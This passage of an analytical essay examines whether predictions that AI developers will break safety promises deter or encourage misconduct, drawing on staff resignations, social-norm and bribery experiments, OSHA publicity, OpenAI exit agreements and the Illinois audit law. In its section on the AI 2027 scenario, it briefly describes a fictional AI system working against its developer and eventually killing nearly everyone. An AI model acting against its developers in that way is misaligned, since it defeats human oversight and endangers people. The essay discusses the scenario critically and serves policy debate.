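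His case is close to the theory's, because he left over misconduct he expected. In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon doesn't seem to have got the expectation from a published forecast. Mint reports that the events that changed his mind included the Hugging Face attack, which an AI developer's systems had already carried out. He told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but concluded that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". Before he left, he met Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project and publishes forecasts about AI. Kokotajlo told him that quitting was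 the right decision, though Coxon may already have made up his mind.

Anthropic lost Coxon, a researcher who was willing to object, and he didn't go into safety research. In November he told AFP that he would ideally like to do such research but didn't think there was enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026).

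He did, however, take his objections to lawmakers, testifying at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, as did Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that one bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties that AI companies pay because of their reports. Such a law would make departing employees a greater risk to a developer with something to hide.

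His resignation also prompted people inside Anthropic to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan" for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's exit seems to have encouraged complaints from those who remained, at least for a few days, whereas Hirschman worried that exit would weaken such complaints.

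#### Distrust of rivals keeps people in

Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Coxon says others at Anthropic stay because they understand the risks but think nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must build the technology themselves. (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries a Turkish translation of his full statement.) He told Mills that sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped to justify pushing ahead.

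If he is right, a prediction that an employee's own company will misbehave gives her a reason to leave, while a prediction that its rivals will misbehave gives her a reason to stay, and perhaps to help it go faster. A critic who says that every AI company will cut corners gives her both reasons, and may drive the most scrupulous people out of the industry while persuading the rest that they must not slow down. This is one former employee's account of his colleagues, who might describe their motives differently.

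#### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published two months before Coxon resigned, shows that fear of what AI developers are doing doesn't always make their staff leave. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produced.

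The letter is poor evidence of resistance among employees because its signatories included the people in charge, and an employee takes little risk by signing what her chief executive has signed. The letter was also a warning about the technology and the pace of work, not a prediction that any company would break its promises. Thompson observes that after such statements, most of the people involved go back to building more powerful AI. Employees who stay can still object later, but they may not.

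Amodei's September essay took up the letter's theme, and the pledges on outside evaluators followed. Since Amodei had signed the letter himself, employees may have influenced him or he may have influenced them. The other signatories may also have made it easier for him to ask competitors to slow down, by showing that senior people at those companies shared his concern.

#### What the figures on hiring and retention can show

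Figures on staff turnover are scarce. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in a 2025 report on technology hiring that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

These numbers fit the idea that a reputation for care attracts and keeps staff, but they also fit other explanations, such as Anthropic's rapid growth and the rising value of its shares. The effect on internal resistance depends on whether cautious people leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, which SignalFire didn't measure. If both groups leave OpenAI at the same rate, the proportion of cautious people among those who remain doesn't change.

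The estimates also predate the events of 2026. Anthropic told investors in October that it might fail to retain key staff, as Boston 25 News notes, but most companies say this when they go public. Departures after its November listing will also be hard to interpret, since employees who can sell their shares may leave just because they are rich. Retention figures also leave out people who turned down or never applied for a job at an AI company because they expected misconduct.

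## Whether being told that misconduct is common makes people misbehave

People who stay at a developer may still behave differently if they keep hearing that everyone in the industry cuts corners. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what most people in one's position do, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what others approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990) that the two can encourage opposite behavior, and that people follow whichever they are focused on at the time. A critic who writes that developers routinely skip safety tests, and that this is a disgrace, draws attention to both.

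In one of their experiments, drivers in a car park found a handbill on their windscreen. Where litter already covered the floor, 32% of drivers dropped the handbill, rising to 54% among those who had just seen someone else drop one. Where the floor was clean, seeing someone litter lowered the share from 14% to 6%, though the difference was only a few drivers. One handbill on a clean floor may remind people that hardly anybody litters there. Exposing a single offender could have the same effect in an industry that people think is mostly honest.

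Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this inside an AI company. In experiments elsewhere, researchers have mostly told people what others already do, which is closer to reporting past misconduct than to predicting it.

### Signs in a park and notes on doors

*Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, which took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilised wood. The researchers rotated four signs among the entrances to three paths over five weeks, while 2,655 visitors passed. They laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path for two hours at a time and counted how many went missing.

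| Message on the sign | Pieces taken | Rate of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

Theft was highest beside the sign about past thieves, and Cialdini and colleagues advise campaigners not to complain about how common bad behaviour is. But the natural comparison is with the sign about the honest majority, and the difference between the two could easily be chance (*p* = 0.166). It becomes significant only when the comparison group combines all three other signs, including the plea not to remove wood, which had the least theft. In total, 55 pieces went missing, and one visitor may have taken several of them, which would make even the significant results less certain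 than they look.

Every path had a sign, so the article can't show whether the message about thieves encouraged theft or discouraged it less than the other messages did. *Yes!* (2008), a popular book that Cialdini co-wrote, gives a theft rate of 2.92% for paths with no sign, but the journal article reports no such paths.

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) looked at people who already behave better than average. The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left a note on each door with the household's daily use and the neighbourhood average. On half of the notes, chosen at random, they also drew a happy face if the household's use was below average or a sad face if it was above.

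Heavy users who got only the figures cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day. Light users who got only the figures raised theirs by 0.89, or about 9%. Light users who also got a happy face raised theirs by 0.24, which was not statistically significant. The pattern was much the same at the final reading several weeks later. Schultz and colleagues conclude that learning the average can make careful people less careful, and that a sign of approval prevents this.

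Some of the increase might have happened without any note. A household that uses little power in one fortnight because somebody is away will usually use more in the next. This is regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) warns that it often gets too little attention in such research. Every household in the San Marcos study got a note, so there was no untreated group to show how much use would have risen anyway.

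Because the happy faces were assigned at random, light users in both groups should have regressed toward the mean equally. The published averages and test statistics imply that consumption in the figures-only group rose by 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day more than in the happy-face group in the short term (*p* of about 0.15) and by 0.88 more in the longer term (*p* of about 0.04). The face probably made some difference, but these data don't show how much the figures alone raised consumption.

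Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) had the control group that the earlier study lacked and a far larger sample, about 600,000 American households. An energy company had sent some of them regular letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and praised efficient households. The letters reduced consumption by 2% on average. The tenth of households that used the least energy reduced their use by 0.3% instead of increasing it, which fits the idea that approval encourages people who are already careful to stay that way.

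### Corruption messages in Lagos and elsewhere

Political scientists have come closer to testing how public complaints about misconduct affect people who could engage in it themselves. For *The curse of good intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) recruited a representative sample of people in Lagos, Nigeria, in December 2019 and January 2020. Participants read either one of five paragraphs about corruption or none. Then 1,200 of them, about 200 per group, played a game for real money.

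Each player had $5 and believed that a stranger elsewhere in the city had $5 too. The player could pay a $1.50 bribe to take the stranger's money and leave with $8.50. The stranger didn't exist, but most players evidently thought he did, since more than half turned down the extra money.

| Message | Share who paid the bribe | Estimated change, in percentage points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | | |
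| Corruption is widespread | 54% | +13 | 0.013 |
| Religious leaders condemn corruption | 50% | +10 | 0.046 |
| The government is successfully fighting corruption | 49% | +8 | 0.114 |
| Corruption hurts local communities, which should fight it | 45% | +3 | 0.493 |
| Corruption steals the taxes people pay | 40% | −2 | 0.773 |

No message significantly reduced bribery overall, and the one most like a prediction of misconduct increased it most. Even that increase has a p-value just above 0.01, the significance threshold under a strict correction for testing five messages.

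The messages did not make people think corruption was more common. Cheeseman and Peiffer suggest that the messages worked by reminding people of what they already believed. If so, the response curve is incomplete, because behaviour in Lagos seems to have changed although expectations did not.

Cheeseman and Peiffer also report that the messages backfired mainly among people who already thought corruption was pervasive. In this group, the message about widespread corruption and the one about religious leaders each raised the chance of paying a bribe by about 20 percentage points. Among everyone else, the tax message lowered it by 15 points.

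Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging*. They reproduced the average effects, although the one for religious leaders was no longer significant in some versions of the analysis. The division into pessimists and others was much less reliable. Nearly 90% of respondents had said that corruption among officials was common or very common. A respondent could say that it was very common, that corruption was very widespread in Nigeria and that most people they knew had paid a bribe, and still not count as a pessimist. When Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues moved the dividing line, the estimates for both groups changed and many were no longer significant.

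They also calculated that, with 200 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more. The largest average effect was 13. Effects found in small experiments tend to be exaggerated, so the true effect of the message about widespread corruption is probably smaller than the measured one.

Studies in other countries have had mixed results on whether such messages backfire. Cheeseman and Peiffer describe a survey of more than 4,000 Costa Ricans in which people who read that a growing number of Costa Ricans were engaging in corruption were more likely to say they would bribe a police officer. This message was closer to a forecast because it described a trend, but the survey measured only what people said they would do.

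Nils Köbis and colleagues tested the opposite message in Manguzi, South Africa, with posters saying that fewer people were paying bribes. Cheeseman and Peiffer count this study among those that found no effect on willingness to bribe, but Köbis and colleagues reported that people bribed less in an experimental game while the posters were up.

Erlich and Gans-Morse ran three experiments in Ukraine between 2017 and 2021 to compare messages about how common corruption is with messages that it is wrong (*Can norm-based information campaigns reduce corruption?*, 2025). A 2023 draft of the same work reports that neither kind backfired. Messages that corruption is wrong had consistent but modest and temporary benefits. Aaron Erlich also helped reanalyse the Lagos data, as one of four researchers, so the two challenges to the backfire effect are not entirely independent.

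Correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about misconduct may work better than either alarming or reassuring them. In *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging*, Ajzenman, Ardanaz and colleagues (2025) tested messages about reforms at the Honduran tax agency. Describing the reforms alone had little effect or made attitudes worse. When the message first corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about corruption and then described the reforms, fewer people said they would evade tax. In a field experiment with about 45,000 taxpayers, this combination also increased the tax people actually paid. This approach can only work where people think misconduct is worse than it is.

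Messages about corruption can also affect people's willingness to resist it. In a survey of 1,000 people in Jakarta, also described by Cheeseman and Peiffer, four quite different messages all lowered confidence that ordinary people could easily help fight corruption. The messages also made people less willing to join a protest or an anti-corruption organisation, but had little effect on their willingness to report corruption. In Papua New Guinea, a message presenting corruption as a local problem made people more favourable to reporting it, while one about how widespread it was had no significant effect.

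### What teachers expect of pupils

Predictions about a person can also come true because other people treat that person differently. The classroom experiments that Biggs discusses began with *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), a study of a Californian primary school by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. They gave teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils and said these pupils were likely to make rapid progress.

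Eight months later, the 65 named pupils had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the 255 others had gained 8.4. The difference came mostly from the youngest children. In the first grade the gains were 27.4 and 12.0, but only seven first graders were on the list. From the third grade up there was no clear effect. Critics added that the test was a poor measure of intelligence in young children.

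Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments. The effect was close to zero when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before the researchers planted the belief. Teachers seem to have paid little attention to the researchers' prediction once they had evidence of their own.

Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005). They concluded that self-fulfilling effects are real but usually small, typically equivalent to a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, about 60% of pupils whose teachers expected much of them would finish in the top half of the class, compared with 40% of those whose teachers expected little. Some studies found much larger effects for pupils from stigmatised groups. The effects did not grow much from year to year and may have tended to fade. Like Biggs, they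 found that teachers' expectations were mostly accurate.

For ethical reasons, researchers in these experiments have mostly told teachers to expect good things of a pupil. As a result, much less is known about the effect of telling them to expect bad things, which is more relevant to predictions of misconduct.

### Economics students and theories of selfishness

Some theories predict that people will generally behave selfishly. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked whether learning such a theory makes people act as it predicts. In a prisoner's dilemma played for money at Cornell University, economics students chose the selfish option 60% of the time and other students 39% of the time. A postal survey of professors found that 9.3% of economists gave nothing to charity, the highest share of any discipline surveyed.

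Selfish people may be more attracted to economics. To separate the effect of training from this selection, Frank, Gilovich and Regan asked students at the start and end of a term how they would respond to small temptations, such as finding a lost envelope with $100 in it. Students in a course that emphasised game theory shifted further towards saying they would act dishonestly than astronomy students did. But the students had chosen their courses, and they only reported what they would do.

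The replies have mostly supported the view that economics attracts more selfish students rather than making students selfish. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen dropped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms and reported in 1996 that people returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined tens of thousands of decisions by students in Zurich about whether to give to two funds for needy students. Business students gave less than others, but they already did so before their first lecture, and the gap did not widen as they studied. In *Does Economics Make You Selfish?* (2021), Daniele Girardi and colleagues followed students through four economics courses and found no discernible effect on the students' selfishness or on how selfish they thought other people were.

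Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued more broadly in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005) that managers who believe people are selfish design organisations around that belief, for example by monitoring staff so closely that nobody does anything voluntarily. They added that the theory that people are selfish makes selfish behaviour seem normal and supplies the language in which people discuss their choices. They presented no new data. Nicolai Foss and Teppo Felin replied that a theory must be at least partly true to take hold in this way, because people abandon false theories that repeatedly fail.

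There is good experimental evidence, however, that wording affects behavior. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two-thirds cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found a similar effect in Sweden, but it disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. The name had apparently changed what players expected of each other, not how selfish they were. A forecast would work the same way in an assurance game, and the Swedish result suggests that solid evidence of what a rival has done can cancel the effect of pessimistic talk.

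### From individuals to AI developers

The experiments on norms and bribery apply most directly to employees who make small decisions that nobody checks. An engineer who gets an odd test result can write it up or ignore it. Like the player in Lagos, she chooses in private, and the choice may have little effect on her. If she reads that engineers at every leading developer ignore such results, she may feel foolish for being the only one who doesn't.

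But an engineer knows much more about her colleagues than a park visitor knows about past visitors. If she sees them write up failed tests every week, a newspaper's claim that nobody does so should have little effect on her, just as a stranger's prediction had little effect on teachers who knew their pupils. New recruits and staff who work alone have less experience to compare with the claim. The San Marcos result suggests that learning what is average would lower standards most among the most careful employees, and that managers could protect those standards by openly approving of them.

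A prediction may also discourage employees from objecting to other people's misconduct. If the Jakarta result applies, repeated claims that misconduct is everywhere could persuade them that complaining is pointless. A more specific claim, such as that a particular team is about to skip a test, may instead give them something to act on, as the local message seems to have done in Papua New Guinea.

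The combined effect of these individual changes depends on the review procedure. Suppose, using the Lagos figures, that each of three reviewers has a 41% chance of approving an incomplete test report, and that a demoralising article raises this to 54%. If a release needs all three approvals and the reviewers decide independently, the chance that an incomplete report gets through more than doubles, from 7% to 16%. If one approval is enough, the chance is much higher to begin with and rises from 79% to 90%.

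The same experiments are much weaker evidence about how a developer's leaders would behave. A chief executive who considers releasing a model without the promised tests has weeks to decide, lawyers who can explain the possible consequences, investors who may object, and a published commitment that critics will quote. The players in Lagos, by contrast, faced no chance of punishment. In February 2026 Anthropic retreated from its unconditional promise, which looks a little like the light users' drift towards the average, but the company gave strategic reasons that no household in San Marcos had.

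The teacher studies apply to leaders in a different way, since regulators and investors have some of a teacher's power over a developer. A regulator who expects dishonesty may demand so much paperwork that the company stops volunteering information. But established developers have long public records, so one more prediction should do little to change how regulators and investors treat them. It could matter more for a new company, or for one that has just replaced its chief executive. If Jussim and Harber's exception for stigmatised groups has a counterpart here, it would be a developer that everyone already distrusts.

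The renamed prisoner's dilemma is the more relevant experiment for leaders deciding how to respond to rivals. It lends some support to the worry that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. But executives, unlike the students, can often find out what their competitors have done before choosing.

There is some evidence on misconduct by whole companies, though again not AI companies. Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, studied more than 2,000 cases in which American companies admitted that their published accounts were wrong. After such an announcement, other companies in the same industry or area became more likely to start manipulating their own profits. They did not become more likely to do so when regulators or shareholders had taken action against the first company.

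These were reports of past misconduct, and companies in the same industry or area may have faced similar pressures to misbehave anyway. But the pattern suggests that managers care less about how many others misbehave than about whether those others get away with it. Predicting that a developer will break its promises may therefore do more harm if the critic adds that nobody will punish the developer.

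## How predictions of misconduct can prevent it

A prediction that a developer will break its promises can also make punishment more likely, because people start to watch the developer and prepare a response. Suppose a developer would gain 10 units by skipping a promised test. Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, and if they did, the developer would lose 60 units through fines, lost customers and departing staff. The expected loss is only 6 units, so the developer skips the test. If a critic publicly predicts this and reporters begin asking about the test, the chance of discovery might rise to 30%. The expected loss is then 18 units, so the developer runs the test and the critic's prediction turns out wrong.

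A prediction can prevent misconduct only if four things happen. The critic must name a breach that someone could look for, and a person with power over the developer must hear about it. That person must be able to find out what the developer did, and the developer must expect the breach to do it more harm than good. If each step has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 24%.

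### Where the steps can fail

If someone predicts that a company will release its next model before its outside evaluators have finished, a regulator has a date to watch and a document to ask for. A prediction that the company "will put profit first" is too vague to check. However, a specific prediction may lead the developer to run the test that everyone is asking about and spend less time on one that nobody mentioned.

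The people who hear the prediction may be unable or unwilling to act on it. A government that wants its country to have the most capable AI may prefer not to delay any developer. A developer's rivals sometimes have a motive to spread the warning. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalls an unpublished scenario he wrote while at OpenAI. Working through it, he realised that once one company pulled ahead, those a few months behind would have an interest in demanding regulation and transparency. Legislators who understand this motive may discount the rivals' warnings even when the warnings are correct.

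Some kinds of misconduct are harder to observe than others. Anyone can see whether a developer published a safety report, but outsiders can't easily tell how hard the developer looked for problems before writing it.

Even a closely watched developer will go ahead if it has enough to gain. If skipping the test gained it 20 units instead of 10, an expected loss of 18 wouldn't stop it. People may also respond strategically to a threat of scrutiny. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in 2001 on an experiment in Minnesota, where the state told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Those on low and middle incomes paid more than a control group did, but the tax reported by high earners fell sharply. Rich taxpayers with good advisers may have treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation, and AI developers, who also have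 good advisers, could respond to scrutiny in a similar way.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity deters companies comes from violations that inspectors had already found in American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers with large fines, with a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region.

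*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. An employer fined $39,000 has probably broken the rules about as badly as one fined $41,000, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the second. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near employers on each side of the cut-off. OSHA had not announced the policy (Johnson's 2022 presentation of the paper), so at first employers had little reason to negotiate fines down to just below the cut-off.

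After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. The effect was smaller further away but extended up to 50 kilometres, and injuries also fell. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical inspection led to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. The nearest employers therefore improved about 1.5 times as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected them.

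Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. This figure is less certain than the finding that press releases helped, since Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* estimated "at least 40" inspections.

Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction. Compliance improved much more where unions were strong, and the American Economic Association reports no improvement where they were weak. The effect was also larger in places with healthy local newspapers. Employers may also have feared losing customers. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Johnson also says that companies' lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press releases than about the fines.

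For neighbouring employers, the press release worked somewhat like a warning that they could be in the newspaper next if they broke the rules. But the agency that issued it had inspected a workplace and imposed a fine. A critic who forecasts misconduct by an AI developer usually has no such evidence and can't fine anyone. AI researchers also lack strong unions, although they are hard to replace and can leave for a rival, which may give them similar leverage.

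### Naming and shaming governments

Publicity has had less consistent effects on governments, which, like leading AI developers, often have nobody above them who can punish them. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. For each year, she counted how many of three sources criticised each government's human rights record: Amnesty International, two Western news magazines, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared the government's conduct the following year with what its earlier record and circumstances would predict.

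She concludes that governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but rarely reduced killings, torture and other political terror, and sometimes increased them. Each additional source of criticism preceded a rise of only 0.047 on a torture scale from 0 to 2. The improvement in political rights was not statistically significant in her main analysis. It was larger, but only marginally significant, when she adjusted for some countries attracting more criticism than others.

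Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. Some leaders can change the law more easily than they can control police, prison guards or militias. Others make an easy improvement in public and offset it with violence. Nigeria's dictator Sani Abacha, for instance, held local elections under international pressure while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting. He also issued a video and a book in which he blamed foreign propaganda for the country's bad image.

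A developer could respond similarly by publishing a more impressive safety framework while cutting the time its staff spend on tests that outsiders never see. Predictions would then reduce visible misconduct but increase hidden misconduct. Formal commitments may not prevent this. In Hafner-Burton's data, governments that had ratified human rights treaties did not respond better to criticism, and often did worse on political rights.

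She warns that causation is hard to establish here. Critics may have concentrated on governments that were already becoming more violent, and those governments might have used even more terror if nobody had criticised them. James Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) is more encouraging. It examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries and found that criticism led governments to reduce later repression.

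The effect of criticism probably depends on who makes it. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes research in which criticism by human rights organisations had a powerful effect when local groups or other governments joined in. A researcher writing in Public Seminar found that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between critic and target, and that shaming often provokes a backlash. If the same holds for AI developers, a prediction that their own staff or customers repeat should deter them more than the same prediction from a rival.

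### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI dropped a practice soon after it was publicised in May 2024, though the publicity concerned past conduct. Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

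Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

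Every step of the preventive route worked in this case. The reports named a specific practice and included documents that anyone could read. OpenAI's current staff had reason to care, because they could expect to face the same terms one day, and they had some power to put pressure on the company. OpenAI could also end the practice easily, because letting former employees speak does not delay a model. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the same week, which also put pressure on the company, so the articles may not have been the only cause of the change. A forecast that OpenAI would one day silence its critics would not have had documents to support it.

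The agreements also show how a developer can suppress well-informed predictions. Former employees are among the people best placed to predict misconduct, because they know which tests managers wanted to skip. If they can't criticise the company without risking their savings, outsiders have to make the predictions with less information.

### The Illinois law on audits

Predictions about a whole industry can lead legislators to impose a duty on everyone in it. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

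Supporters of the Illinois AI safety bill argued that developers would not reliably police themselves. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, complained that "the AI companies grade their own homework", as *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, compared AI to the Wild West and wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in the words of the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Their prediction was roughly that companies that check their own work will eventually let something dangerous through. Neither named a promise that a particular developer would break.

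The duty that followed closely fits that prediction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

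Such audits could reduce misconduct in two ways. They raise the chance that somebody discovers a broken promise, and because every large developer must undergo them, they give each one better evidence that its rivals are being careful.

The act is weaker on punishment. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer just large enough to be covered by the audit rule takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Most of the deterrent would have to come from publicity about a bad audit, so the act would work much as OSHA did when employers feared its press releases more than its fines.

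Opponents doubted that anyone was qualified to do the audits. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, who represents a group of AI start-ups, as saying that no company in the United States was accredited to audit such models. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that the Republican leader in the state senate said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing it. Legislators then added a requirement that auditors demonstrate competence, including experience working with AI safety specialists. But a developer can still forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and can redact trade secrets from the published report.

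The audit also checks mainly whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer that promises less can comply more easily, so the law may encourage weaker frameworks. It partly guards against this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

Predictions of misconduct do not fully explain the law. Illinois modelled the bill on laws in California and New York, and the industry's lobbyists had urged states to adopt similar rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Schweikert reports that Anthropic was among those who recommended the amendments, one of which moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).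 Predictions that companies would cheat were presumably about as common in New York as in Illinois, so something else must explain why only Illinois kept the audits. The audits' effect on developers' conduct will not be known before 2028.

### AI 2027

The best-known public forecast of a developer racing ahead despite danger is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. The company finds evidence that its most capable system is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps going at full speed and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which it slows down and regains control.

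In a footnote, *AI 2027* denies attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Its authors later added that 2027 had been the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence in their forecasts, and that their median estimate was somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander hoped the scenario would make short timelines feel plausible or at least get people to discuss specifics.

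Critics thought the scenario's form undermined these intentions. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, called the scenario highly counterproductive because, in her view, it made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and hid people's power to change them. Some readers also took the story to be mainly about the danger of losing to China, a reading that would strengthen the rhetoric of an AI race.

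Kokotajlo shares part of this worry. He told jasmi.news that AI companies would probably cite *AI 2027* to raise money, and to justify cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or to a careless competitor. But he thinks they would find some other justification if the scenario didn't exist, so it makes little difference to their behaviour. He also says that many people at AI companies already expect something like it. If so, the scenario can't have raised their expectations much, and under the simple response curve it would have little influence on them. Each company could still have learned from it what its rivals' investors and political allies were now reading.

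The scenario's assumption that there will be no meaningful regulation may be more harmful than the race it depicts. An early draft assumed that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would become law, but this changed after the governor vetoed the bill. As with contagious accounting fraud, a forecast that nobody will stop OpenBrain might tempt real developers more than a forecast that OpenBrain will be reckless. The Illinois law at least casts doubt on the assumption that there will be no regulation.

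#### What it did to its readers

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks and that team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, among other places. The scenario got attention, but nobody seems to have measured whether readers changed their minds or their plans.

Vice President JD Vance, the most powerful known reader of "AI 2027", told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI.

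Some people regard Vance's answer as proof that the scenario failed, since he had read about the dangers of racing and still worried most about losing. Others are encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. American officials had talked about beating China for years before April 2025, and nobody knows how Vance would have answered if he hadn't read the scenario, so neither group can tell what effect it had on him. There is also no evidence that the scenario contributed to the pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026.

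### Whether to publish

People who fear that predictions are self-fulfilling have reason to withhold them, or to make them less vivid and less certain. Kokotajlo compares this to noticing a bus is heading for a cliff and keeping quiet in case the driver accelerates. He thinks the best hope is that the driver will brake, although he admits to losing some sleep over the possibility of making things worse.

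His defence depends on the forecast affecting the public more than it affects developers. If companies will do what they want whatever anyone writes, a scenario can neither make them race nor, by itself, make them stop. It can help only if voters, legislators or employees react to it and have some power to restrain the companies.

The dispute is partly about probabilities. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 50% if a critic keeps quiet. If she publishes, rival developers hurry and the chance rises to 60%, unless legislators respond, in which case it falls to 20%. Publishing lowers the overall chance of misconduct if legislators are more than 25% likely to respond. A softer version would raise the chance of misconduct to only 55% if legislators ignored it, but they would be half as likely to respond.

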